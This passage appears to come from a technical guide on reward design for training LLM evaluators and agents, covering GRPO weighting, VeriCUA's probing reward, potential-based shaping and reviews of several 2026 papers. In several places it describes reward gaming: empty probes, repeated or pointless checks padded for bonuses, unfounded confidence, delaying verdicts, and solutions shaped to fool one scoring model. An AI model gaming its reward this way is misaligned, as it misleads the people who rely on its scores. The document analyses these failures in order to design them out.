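The instruction-following score has half the verdict's weight in the reward formula but slightly more influence on training. If the score's average is still rising, the designer can leave its weight unchanged. If the average has been flat for a few hundred steps while the spread stays high, the evaluator is probably guessing or the labels are inconsistent. The designer should then check a sample of labels before changing the weight, since a higher weight would only amplify the noise.

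Three more figures are cheap to record:

- The share of groups in which a term varies at all. Under GDPO, this shows how often a nearly saturated term still produces large advantages.
- The correlation between each term and the final advantage. A negative value means that training is pushing the term down, whatever its written weight.
- The share of groups in which all verdicts agree but the advantages aren't zero. In those groups the lesser terms control the whole update.

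A reward term with a high average and almost no spread needs no attention under GRPO. Under GDPO, it is worth reducing its weight or turning it into a gate if its rare failures dominate the groups they occur in. A term with a low average and no spread looks the same in the last column of the log, but its rollouts all fail alike, so changing its weight can't help. The evaluator first needs easier inputs, partial credit or supervised examples.

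If the verdict's share keeps shrinking while agreement on held-out reports is still poor, raising its weight is reasonable. In the log above, doubling the weight to 0.8 would raise the verdict's share from 33% to about 50%. It is better to make one such change at a time and judge it by agreement on the held-out reports, counting unreadable outputs as wrong. The total reward is not useful for this comparison, because changing a weight changes the total even if the evaluator's behavior stays the same.

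## Rewarding the steps of a multi-step evaluation

An evaluator that can open files and run code has to decide what to check and when it has seen enough. Most of the rewards described so far depend only on the evaluator's final output. On the sales summary, a verdict of "fail" earns the same reward whether the evaluator added up the figures or guessed.

One way to teach these decisions is to keep a single reward at the end but make it depend on whether the evaluator looked for evidence. VeriCUA, the judge of computer-use agents, does this. The alternative is to reward individual checks, but then it is harder to avoid rewarding useless ones.

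### How the VeriCUA judge works

Wang and colleagues train only one of VeriCUA's two models, the Judge. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots, and writes three to five checks. It returns "success" if every check is satisfied, "failure" if any is violated, and "uncertain" otherwise. If the verdict is "uncertain", the second model, the Probe, operates the desktop for up to 15 steps and reports back. The Judge then decides again, and it can call the Probe at most twice.

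The Probe stays frozen during training, so any improvement comes from the Judge's choices. The wording of a check affects how well the Probe can carry it out. One task was to disable a feature called Presenter Console. When an untrained Judge's check named only that condition, the Probe took nine steps and never found the setting. The trained Judge's check also named the menu, and the Probe needed two steps.

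Because each desktop allows only one attempt, there is no second attempt to show whether the Judge could have reached the right verdict without probing. Wang and colleagues therefore build a preference about probing into the reward:

| Outcome | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid output | −1.0 | −1.0 |

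The reward does not depend on the number of Probe calls or steps, so once the Judge has called the Probe, calling it again does not lower the reward.

### When probing pays

Let $p$ be the Judge's chance of being right if it decides now, and $q$ its chance of being right after probing. If it always reaches a verdict, the expected rewards are

$$\text{stop: } p - 0.7(1-p) = 1.7p - 0.7 \qquad\qquad \text{probe: } 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

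Probing has the higher expected reward when

$$p < \frac{q + 0.4}{1.7}$$

If a probe would raise the Judge's chance of being right to 80%, probing increases its expected reward only when the current chance is below about 71%. If a probe would settle the question completely, the threshold is about 82%. A Judge that is 85% sure therefore earns more by stopping (0.745) than by running a probe that would settle the question (0.70). This is a reasonable trade if probes use a lot of resources, but it leads to some avoidable errors.

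Unfortunately, the rule can also reward a probe that adds nothing. Setting $q = p$ gives $0.7p < 0.4$, so an empty probe increases the expected reward when $p$ is below about 0.57. Probing lowers the reward by 0.3 if the verdict is right but raises it by 0.4 if the verdict is wrong. A Judge that is close to guessing can therefore benefit from calling the Probe and ignoring the result. At $p = 0.5$, the expected reward is 0.15 for stopping and 0.20 for an empty probe.

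Roughly speaking, the schedule favours probing when a verdict from the screenshots alone is likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues write that it does so exactly in those cases, but it can also reward a useful probe when the current verdict is probably right, or a useless one when the Judge is merely unsure.

In practice, the penalty for unresolved outputs reduces the incentive for empty probes. At $p = q = 0.5$, stopping becomes the better choice once probing has a little over a 4% chance of ending without a verdict. But the Judge can avoid that penalty by guessing, since it loses only 0.3 even if its guess after probing is certain to be wrong. The schedule therefore trains the Judge to commit to a verdict. This suits a judge whose verdict becomes another agent's reward, but it would be wrong for one that should pass doubtful cases to a person.

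A designer can remove the incentive for empty probes by ensuring that probing reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict by no more than it reduces the reward for a right one. Changing the −0.3 to −0.4 makes both reductions 0.3, so an empty probe lowers the expected reward whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A flat deduction of 0.3 for probing is stricter, because a probe must then raise the chance of a right verdict by about 18 percentage points to be worthwhile, however sure the Judge already is.

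### What training changed

Wang and colleagues first trained the Judge to imitate about 1,270 verification attempts in which a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, had reached the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning with the schedule above. For the 4-billion-parameter Judge, imitation raised agreement on the desktop benchmark from 73.73% to 79.41%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 82.00%, mostly through gains on judgments that used the Probe.

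The smaller gain is less certain. The 95% interval around the final figure runs from 80.08% to 83.78%, so the result after imitation lies just outside it. The interval is also probably too narrow, because its width implies that it was calculated as if the four judgments of each desktop were independent.

All of the training used desktop tasks, and the benefit on other devices was uneven:

| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web |
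|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% |
| 4-billion-parameter model, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% |

On the desktop benchmark, the trained Judge only matched GPT-5.4. Its higher overall average comes from the other two benchmarks, which have 100 recorded attempts each. With so few attempts, the 1.25-point gain on web tasks could easily be due to chance.

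The test set also leaves out unstable desktops, which are some of the hardest cases to evaluate during training. Wang and colleagues kept a desktop only if re-running the agent's actions six times gave the same outcome and nearly the same final screens, which let them test every judge fairly on a fresh copy.

The savings in probing are clearer. On the desktop benchmark, the trained Judge used 56.9% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with two worked examples in its prompt. Wang and colleagues also examined 33 cases in which the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence. In these cases, 61.9% of the Probe's actions reached relevant evidence when it followed the trained Judge's checks, compared with 47.6% when it followed GPT-5.4's. Aimless scrolling and waiting made up 5.5% of its actions with the trained Judge and 16.2% with GPT-5.4.

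The contribution of the evidence itself is harder to determine. Switching probing off lowered the trained Judge's agreement by almost eight points. But the Judge had learned to answer "uncertain" and wait for evidence, and it presumably still did so when none was coming. Because "uncertain" never matches a label, forcing a guess in those cases would have closed part of the gap.

When the trained Judge supplied the reward for training a computer-use agent, it probed on only 4.28% of judgments and its agreement was 81.4%. The untrained Judge probed on 5.70%, and its agreement was 77.8%. Since at most 4.28% of the trained Judge's verdicts followed a probe, at least 14.3 of its 18.6 points of disagreement came from verdicts without one. Its agreement on all the verdicts it gave without probing was therefore between 81% and 85%.

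That range includes 82%, the threshold above which even a perfect probe lowers the expected reward under this schedule. An average can include many uncertain cases, so this doesn't prove that the schedule made the Judge stop too early, but it is a plausible cause and easy to test. Raising the reward for a right verdict after probing from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise that threshold to 94%. The reward for a wrong verdict after probing would then have to be −0.6 or lower so that empty probes don't increase the expected reward. Wang and colleagues' ablations vary the training stage, the number of Probe calls and the size of the Probe, but not the reward schedule.

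### The trouble with paying for checks

VeriCUA's reward still covers the whole attempt. If the Judge wrote one decisive check and two pointless ones before reaching the right verdict, training reinforces all three. *ECHO* (2026), a method for training agents that ask questions, raises the general objection that a step can appear in a successful rollout without deserving credit. Credit should depend on how useful the step's evidence was, given what the agent already believed.

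The obvious remedy, a bonus for each check, also rewards repeated checks. If the business-report evaluator earns 1 for a right verdict and 0.1 for every check it runs, opening the same spreadsheet ten times earns it as much as a right verdict.

Under GRPO, shrinking the bonus for each check doesn't stop it from rewarding repeated checks. Suppose four rollouts in a group all reach the right verdict, with 2, 3, 3 and 8 checks. Their verdict rewards are equal, so subtracting the group mean removes them, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the bonus. The advantages are −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. The update reinforces the rollout with 8 checks even if 5 of them were repeats.

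Giving no reward for repeated checks stops the evaluator from earning more by running the same check again, and a cap on tool calls, such as TIR-Judge's limit of three, restricts how much it can gain from unnecessary checks. But the evaluator can still use its allowed calls on new but irrelevant checks, such as confirming that the file has a title. To avoid rewarding those, the reward has to depend on what a check achieves.

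### Paying for changes in potential

This problem arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. In one early experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles, because it could earn the reward for approaching the goal on every lap. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which behaviour is best.

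Their method starts with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that measures how promising each state is. The extra reward for moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is the change in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Adding up the extra rewards over a rollout of $T$ steps, discounted in the same way, gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

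Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last remain. If the potential of the final state is zero by definition, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every rollout from the same start. The extra rewards therefore can't make one course of action better than another overall. Without a discount, a loop that returns to the same state adds no net extra reward.

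*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any extra reward without this form makes an inferior policy look best in some environments. A flat bonus per check lacks this form because no potential can rise by the same amount every time the evaluator goes round a loop.

For an evaluator, a natural potential is the probability that it would give the reference verdict if it had to decide now. The training code can read this probability from the model after each observation, without showing it the label. On the sales summary, whose label is "fail", a rollout might go as follows, with no discount:

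| Constructed step | Probability of "fail" afterwards | Change in potential | Flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | | |
| Count the words | 0.35 | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| Add up the sales figures | 0.90 | +0.55 | +0.1 |
| Add them up again | 0.90 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Give the verdict | 0 by definition | −0.90 | 0 |
| Total | | −0.40 | +0.3 |

The flat bonus is the same for all three checks. The change in potential rewards the check that found the wrong total and gives nothing for the repeated check. The changes in potential sum to −0.40, the starting potential with its sign reversed, as the proof requires. The reward for the verdict is added to this sum.

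### How GRPO cancels the shaping

That guarantee has an awkward consequence for GRPO. As *TAPO* (2026) explains in a summary of such methods, GRPO adds up the rewards of all the steps in a rollout and gives every step the resulting advantage. All rollouts in a group start from the same report, so shaping changes each rollout's reward $r_i$ to

$$r_i' = r_i - \Phi(s_0)$$

Subtracting the same constant from every reward in a group leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the shaping has no effect.

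Suppose each of rollouts A to D from the first section runs one check and then gives its verdict. A and D, which read the figures, add them up, while B and C, which didn't, count the words.

| Constructed rollout | Shaping for the check | Shaping for the verdict | Verdict reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds up, "fail" | +0.50 | −0.90 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B: counts words, "fail" | −0.05 | −0.35 | 1 | 0.60 |
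| C: counts words, "pass" | −0.05 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.40 |
| D: adds up, "pass" | +0.50 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.40 |

The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as with the verdict reward alone, so the extra probability calculation after every step has no effect on training. Groups in which every verdict is wrong still produce no update.

The cancellation depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code. If the shaping formula uses a discount but the code adds up the rewards without one, the total becomes

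$$-\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The second part unintentionally penalizes long rollouts, especially those that reach a high potential early. With a discount of 0.99 and ten intermediate states with a potential of 0.9, the penalty is only 0.09. But when all the verdicts in a group agree, the penalty is the only thing that varies, so it determines the whole update.

VeriCUA's setting is an exception because each attempt in a batch starts from a different desktop, so subtracting $\Phi(s_0)$ would correct for difficulty. With a verdict reward of 0 or 1, a right verdict would earn 0.05 on a desktop where the Judge started with a 95% chance of giving it, and 0.70 where it started with a 30% chance. The correction could make the updates less noisy, although every step in an attempt would still share one advantage.

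### Keeping the final potential

Another way to prevent the cancellation is to keep the potential of the final state instead of setting it to zero. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) does this to train agents on long computing tasks. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate results and computes a potential from 0 to 1. The total reward for a rollout is a quarter of the final potential, plus 1 if the agent passes the final test.

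They tried the scoring on 24 groups of eight rollouts. No rollout passed, so a reward based only on passing would have produced no update, but the potentials varied within every group.

Over a whole rollout, this is a graded terminal reward, because it depends only on the files at the end. It also loses the guarantee. A passing rollout always earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, but the average reward can still be higher for the agent that passes less often. An agent that passes 30% of the time and whose failures end 95% complete averages about 0.54, while one that passes 40% of the time and makes no progress when it fails averages 0.50. By Hu and colleagues' calculation, this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

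If the final potential were kept, an evaluator would be rewarded for giving the reference verdict a high probability just before deciding. In a group where every verdict is wrong, the rollout that gave the reference verdict the highest probability would get the highest advantage. But if that advantage applied to the whole rollout, training would reinforce the wrong verdict along with the useful checks. Partial credit for the accuracy score caused the same problem, as discussed earlier.

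### Giving each step its own advantage

To separate a good check from a bad verdict, the algorithm has to compute their advantages separately. The simplest version compares the changes in potential across the group for the check and the verdict rewards across the group for the verdict. For the four rollouts above, this gives

| Constructed rollout | One advantage for the rollout | Check's own advantage | Verdict's own advantage |
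|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds up, "fail" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B: counts words, "fail" | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C: counts words, "pass" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D: adds up, "pass" | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Training now encourages D to add up the figures and discourages it from passing the report anyway. It no longer reinforces B's choice of check just because the verdict happened to be right. If all four verdicts in a group were wrong, the verdicts would get no update, but the checks still would.

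*CIGPO* (2026), a method for agents that read evidence before answering, rewards each reading step by the amount it raised the log-probability of the correct answer. It rewards the final step with the answer's score.

Crediting a step only for the immediate change in probability can leave necessary preparation unrewarded. If the sales figures are in a compressed archive, the evaluator has to unpack it before adding them up, but unpacking leaves the probability of "fail" unchanged and so receives no reward. A step can also receive a discounted share of later changes. If adding up the figures in the next step raises the probability by 0.50, a discount factor of 0.9 gives the unpacking step 0.45.

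If each step is credited with everything that follows, without a discount, and the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards from step $t$ to the end add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$. This sum depends only on the situation before the step, so it is the same whichever check the evaluator runs next. It can reduce noise by correcting for how promising the situation already was, but it can't favour one check over another. For shaping to help under GRPO, steps therefore need separate advantages, and these must also either give near-term changes extra weight or keep the final potential.

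Older algorithms keep an estimate of each action's value, so they can use a potential to set their initial estimates instead of shaping the reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that both methods lead these algorithms to make the same updates. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it can't use a potential to initialize them.

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, known as IGPO, uses the rise in the model's own probability of the correct answer as the reward for each turn. For an answer $a$ of $L$ tokens, the potential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

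$$\Phi(s_t) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi(a_j \mid s_t, a_{<j})\right)$$

Taking the mean stops long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. IGPO normalises the rewards of all turns in the group together and credits each turn with a discounted sum of the normalised rewards that follow. The last turn gets only the outcome reward, with no final subtraction to return the potential to zero, so IGPO also rewards being confident in the correct answer before giving it.

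*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares each turn only with the same turn in other rollouts of the group. Once a search has found the decisive document, later searches can add little, so they would look poor beside the first even if they were sensible. The method also divides the accumulated sum by the square root of the number of terms, since a sum over more turns tends to be larger.

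Even steps from the same turn of different rollouts can be poorly matched. Chen, Zong and colleagues found that the similarity of the rollouts' contexts fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth. By then, the report evaluator might be adding up figures in one rollout and reading the client's instructions in another. GiGPO, a method described in *TAPO*, compares only steps that began from the same observation. This is fairer, but free-form evaluations may contain few such matches after the first step.

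All these normalisations also break the telescoping, because changes divided by different standard deviations at different turns no longer cancel. A designer who uses them can't rely on Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee and has to check that agreement improves.

### Choosing the potential

The potential determines which checks the evaluator learns to run. In the example, counting the words earned a negative reward because it lowered the probability of "fail", even though the instruction-following score depends on the word count. A potential for an evaluator with three outputs should cover all three labels. If counting the words also raised the probability of the correct instruction-following score from 0.50 to 0.80 and left the probability of the correct accuracy score unchanged, the average change over the three labels would be about +0.08.

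Another weakness of using the evaluator's own probability of the correct verdict is that the evaluator might raise it by writing "this report is clearly wrong" before opening the spreadsheet. Over a balanced training set, this unfounded confidence gains nothing on average, because it loses as much reward on good reports as it gains on bad ones. If most of the reports deserve to fail, however, it increases the average reward. *CIGPO* measures the probability with a frozen copy of the model, so the model used for measurement doesn't change during training. Its formula conditions on the question and the evidence, and a designer can likewise leave the evaluator's own reasoning out of the measurement.

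A change in probability doesn't by itself teach the evaluator to stop, because a useless check costs nothing. A small fee per check does. Suppose an evaluator's beliefs are well calibrated, it thinks a report should fail with probability $p$, and a check would settle the matter. Before the check, the expected probability on the true verdict is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and afterwards it is 1. The expected gain is therefore

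$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

The expected gain from the check is 0.50 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.095 at $p = 0.95$. With a fee of 0.1, the evaluator should run a decisive check unless it is already about 95% sure of either verdict. A check that adds nothing has an expected gain of zero, so it never covers the fee. VeriCUA's schedule doesn't guarantee this when the Judge is unsure.

Without reference labels, another model's score could serve as the potential. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. This average changes smoothly and tends to rise as an agent works through a task. But a score can rise with the number of steps even if the steps aren't useful, and if the scoring model overlooks wrong totals, the evaluator would get no credit for finding one. Labels are a safer basis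 for the potential where they exist, as they usually do in evaluator training.

The potential is most exact when the designer has planted the faults in the reports. Hu and colleagues build their tasks by generating a complete and correct set of records, corrupting it according to a recorded plan, and keeping the original as the answer key. An evaluator's designer could similarly alter known figures in correct sales summaries and define the potential as the share of alterations the evaluator has located.

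An evaluator that marks every figure as suspicious would find every planted fault, so the scoring would need to penalise false alarms. Hu and colleagues score sets of records on both precision and recall, which would do this. They also cap the credit for each stage at the score of its weakest prerequisite, so a correct-looking result built on a wrong table earns nothing. Before using a task, they make 14 attempts to game it and require each to score zero. Planted faults limit what the evaluator learns, because a generator that only alters totals gives it no practice in spotting a misleading explanation for a slow March.

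## Per-step feedback compared with one score at the end

Step rewards need extra labels or computation, so a designer should first work out how much the evaluator can learn from a single score at the end.

A final score shows which steps matter only through averages over many rollouts. Suppose adding up the sales figures raises the constructed evaluator's chance of a right verdict from 50% to 90%. Rollouts with this check then score 0.9 on average, and those without it score 0.5. About nine rollouts of each kind are enough to make that gap twice its standard error. If a check raises the chance only from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 of each. A final score therefore works well for short evaluations that depend on one or two checks. In a long evaluation where many steps each contribute a little, feedback on each step could greatly reduce the training needed.

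With per-step feedback, an evaluator can also learn from groups in which every verdict is wrong. If each step has its own advantage, training can reinforce opening the right spreadsheet without reinforcing the wrong verdict that followed.

A final score is harder to game than step rewards when the label is correct. The evaluator can guess a verdict, but it can't make a wrong verdict match the label by appearing to do useful work. Step rewards often depend on a person's or model's opinion of what useful work looks like, and during training, evaluators tend to learn to exploit its errors. A final score also lets the evaluator choose its method. It might discover that a sales total is wrong by adding up the column, or by noticing that one region supposedly sold more than the whole company. Step labels that reward only adding up the column would give it nothing for the quicker method.

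The experiments below train agents to repair software, play text games, move a robot arm, solve maths problems or question simulated patients; none trains an evaluator. Several of the papers call a reward "dense" even when it arrives only once, so sorting the results by when the feedback arrives makes them easier to interpret.

### Partial credit at the end

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. They tried a reward of 1 if the model's code passed the project's whole test suite and 0 otherwise, and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. They also tried replacing the project's tests with tests that another model had written.

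| Reward at the end of the attempt | Result on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 4.0% |
| All tests must pass | 4.2% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |
| Share of the project's own tests passed | 22% |

The all-or-nothing reward failed because the untrained model solved at most 4% of tasks. With four rollouts per group, at least 85% of groups ($0.96^4$) would contain no success and produce no update. Partial credit gives the rollouts in most of those groups different rewards, so the model can learn from them.

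The size of the gain is less certain. The table calls these figures success rates, but Wang and Ammanabrolu write elsewhere that they measure performance on SWE-Gym by the share of tests passed, which is also what the winning reward gives credit for. An agent could do well on that measure without finishing a single task. The test set also has only 25 tasks. The experiment is good evidence that partial credit can restart stalled training, but weaker evidence that it helps agents finish more tasks. The model-written tests achieved less than a third of the improvement, so partial credit also needs good labels.

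*T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) applied partial credit to a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters, on command-line tasks that can take more than 300 turns. Each task has automatic checks, and the reward is the number that pass divided by 20. The paper calls this a "dense process reward", but the agent receives it on the last token, so it is a single graded score at the end.

The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then spreads this one number over the steps. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. With the settings Yang and colleagues chose, the advantage of a token at step $t$ is

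$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction just before that token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the constructed evaluator adds up the sales figures and 0.9 afterwards. If the verdict is right and earns 1, the decision to add them up gets an advantage of +0.5 and the verdict gets +0.1. GRPO would give both the same advantage. A pointless check at the same moment would also get +0.5 in a successful rollout, but it would get −0.5 in a failed one, and the two would cancel over many rollouts if the prediction of 0.5 is accurate. A critic therefore gives different steps different credit without any step labels, though the credit is still noisy.

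T1 started from a model trained on example solutions, which solved 49.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Reinforcement learning with partial credit raised this to 64.0% at the best checkpoint. An earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward improved only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but it also used different tasks, a weaker starting model and a critic without prior training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no ablation isolates the effect of the reward, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to partial credit.

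Their comparison of algorithms is closer to controlled, because GRPO and PPO used the same training tasks and reward. GRPO's average reward fluctuated without a trend, while PPO's rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in 50 steps. On the benchmark, GRPO solved 46 tasks at steps 10 and 20, and PPO solved 50 at step 10. Repeated evaluations of one checkpoint vary by about three tasks, so GRPO's flat training curve is better evidence than the benchmark difference. GRPO also trained on fewer distinct tasks per step, since it uses several attempts at each one.

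Wang and Ammanabrolu found a wider gap in TextWorld, a text game in which an agent moves through rooms and handles objects. On a harder version of the game, their 7-billion-parameter model won 28% of games before training, 36% after GRPO and 72% after PPO. Both results suggest that better credit assignment may help more on long tasks than additional rewards.

A critic takes a lot of compute, and T1's is as large as the agent. In the earlier run, where the critic started without preparation, its predictions were worse than a constant guess on 30 of 58 logged steps. In trials with a smaller agent, better predictions from the critic didn't raise the agent's reward.

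In the remaining result on partial credit, Kwok and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and gave each answer one additional score for the quality of its reasoning. Over three runs, the model reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps. This figure leaves out the computation for the additional scoring, which requires another model to compare the answers in each group, so total computation could stay the same or increase.

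### Feedback at individual steps

Another TextWorld experiment tests most directly how often feedback should come. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simple quests with three reward schedules, using PPO and RLOO. RLOO, like GRPO, compares whole rollouts of the same task. Before training, the model won 29% of games.

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (only on completing the quest) | 41% | 35% |
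| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

PPO did best with the most frequent rewards, but with rewards about every three steps it did no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that reward density has to suit the algorithm. The table supports this but doesn't show why performance dipped. With 100 test games, each figure has a sampling error of about five points, and the paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison.

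RLOO's improvement may not come from crediting individual steps. Standard RLOO adds up a rollout's rewards and gives every token the same advantage, and the paper describes token-level credit only for PPO. If the experiment used standard RLOO, intermediate rewards would have acted as partial credit for unfinished quests. That would also explain why more frequent rewards didn't help further.

The robot experiment by Kwok and colleagues did reward individual steps. After each attempt at one task with a bottle of ketchup, a vision-language model looked at the recorded frames and scored the progress up to each step. The training reward for a step was

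$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \lambda\,\rho_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the reward from the simulator, $\rho_t$ is the progress score from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is its weight. The algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, learns the value of individual actions, so it can use feedback at each step. Over five runs, the robot reached the same success rates in about 1.8 times fewer steps, and its final success rate was 0.76 instead of 0.69.

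This is the clearest gain from true per-step feedback among these studies, but copying the formula for an evaluator would be risky because it rewards the *level* of progress at every step, whereas potential-based shaping rewards the change. An evaluator that had already found the wrong total could keep collecting 0.9 per step by delaying its verdict. Comparing the 1.8 with the 10% saving on maths also doesn't show that step rewards are better than partial credit, because the task, the algorithm and the kind of model all differ.

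### Letting the outcome control the step scores

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compares the two kinds of feedback using the same step scores, which makes its experiment more informative than the others. The agents solve maths problems. A process reward model, trained to judge steps of reasoning, scores each step, and a program checks the final answer.

VeriGate uses the step scores only when every rollout in a group gets the wrong answer. If some are right and some are wrong, it applies ordinary GRPO. The step scores still affect a large share of the training data. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard problem set. After one pass of GRPO, the figure was still 39.9%.

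When the gate opens, VeriGate credits step $j$ of rollout $i$ with its own score and all later ones, and normalises over every step in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

Agrawal and colleagues also tested VeriGate without its gate, and an older method, which multiplies the step scores into one score per rollout, both with and without a gate. The following table averages their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model over six benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO, which uses no step scores, averages 24.8%.

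| Use of the step scores | Always, in place of the outcome | Only when every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One combined score per rollout | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Without the gate, both methods do worse than ignoring the step scores. The combined score is especially harmful, and separate credit is less so. With the gate, both beat ordinary GRPO, and separate credit adds only about one more point, so most of the benefit comes from deciding when to trust the step scores.

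The paper's headline gains look larger than the absolute gains because they are averages of relative improvements. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the reported 12% gain is 1.6 percentage points, and the average counts a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME as a 50% improvement. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses only outcomes, averages 26.6% with the smaller model, about one point below VeriGate. Without repeated runs, that difference is too small to justify building a step-scoring model.

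Agrawal and colleagues also show what goes wrong when step scores replace the outcome score. On a set of hard problems, they scored the agents with the process reward model used in training and with another that was not, then compared the results.

| Agent's training | Score from the training model | Score from the other model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined step scores, no gate | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
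| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The ungated agent had learned to write tidy, numbered solutions that one scoring model rated highly. VeriGate's solutions scored better with the independent model, but VeriGate solved no more of these problems than the ungated agent did.

The formula gives early steps higher advantages simply because more steps follow them, and longer solutions can gain for the same reason. If a solution has four steps that each score 0.5, the sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. With no other rollouts in the group, the advantages would be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, although the steps are equally good. In an evaluator, this might usefully discourage a wrong verdict at the end, but it would also reward stretching out the evaluation.

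### Stopping too early

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studies the agents most like a multi-step evaluator. Each agent starts with an incomplete case, requests findings one at a time from a simulated patient record, and then commits to an action such as emergency treatment, much as an evaluator opens files and then gives a verdict. Because the simulator's probabilities are known, Murphy and Saenz can calculate the best possible policy and check whether training moves the agent towards it.

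The basic reward is the value of the chosen action minus 0.03 per question. Murphy and Saenz compare it with a version that adds credit for reducing uncertainty about the patient's condition:

$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t \left(H_{t-1} - H_t\right)$$

Here $U$ is the value of the action, $n$ is the number of questions and $H_t$ is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty remaining after question $t$. The paper calls the added credit dense, but GRPO receives only the total. The sum also telescopes to $H_0 - H_T$, so it depends only on how much uncertainty is left when the agent commits, which makes it a graded terminal reward for the evidence gathered.

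They trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on 300 simulated cases of chest or abdominal pain and tested it on 60 others. The next table shows averages over three runs for the two main rewards and single results for the rest. "Near-best at least once" is the share of the 35 moderate-risk cases in which at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward.

| Training | Value | Questions | Near-best at least once |
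|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Outcome and question fee | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| The same, plus information credit | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Separate updates for asking and deciding | 0.304 | 5.0 | 74% |

The best policy asks 3.9 questions on average. Outcome training raised the average value but moved the agent's average number of questions further from 3.9. In one emergency case, the agent most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, whereas the best policy would have gathered four findings and started emergency treatment.

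Information credit helped, but less than the paper's subtitle, *When Dense Rewards Beat Outcome Rewards*, suggests. The agent still asked fewer questions than before training, and the difference in value is only slightly larger than its standard error. The improvement on moderate-risk cases is more convincing, but one good attempt in twelve is not reliable behaviour. The test set contains two high-risk cases, too few to support any claim about emergencies.

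GRPO's normalisation probably explains the early stopping. When all the rollouts in a group choose the same action, their rewards differ only in the fee, so the fee determines the whole update, however small it is. A small bonus per check would do the same. In every such case, training pushes the agent to ask less, whether its decision is right or wrong. So the training that Murphy and Saenz call "outcome-only" doesn't quite test outcomes alone. They don't report a run without the fee, which would show how much of the early stopping the fee causes.

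T1 shows the opposite tendency. Its reward includes no per-step penalty, and its agent's average number of turns roughly doubled during training. On the benchmark, the final agent took 94 turns per task, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning. Some of the extra work was probably useful, but on six failed tasks it ran for 164 to 473 turns before timing out.

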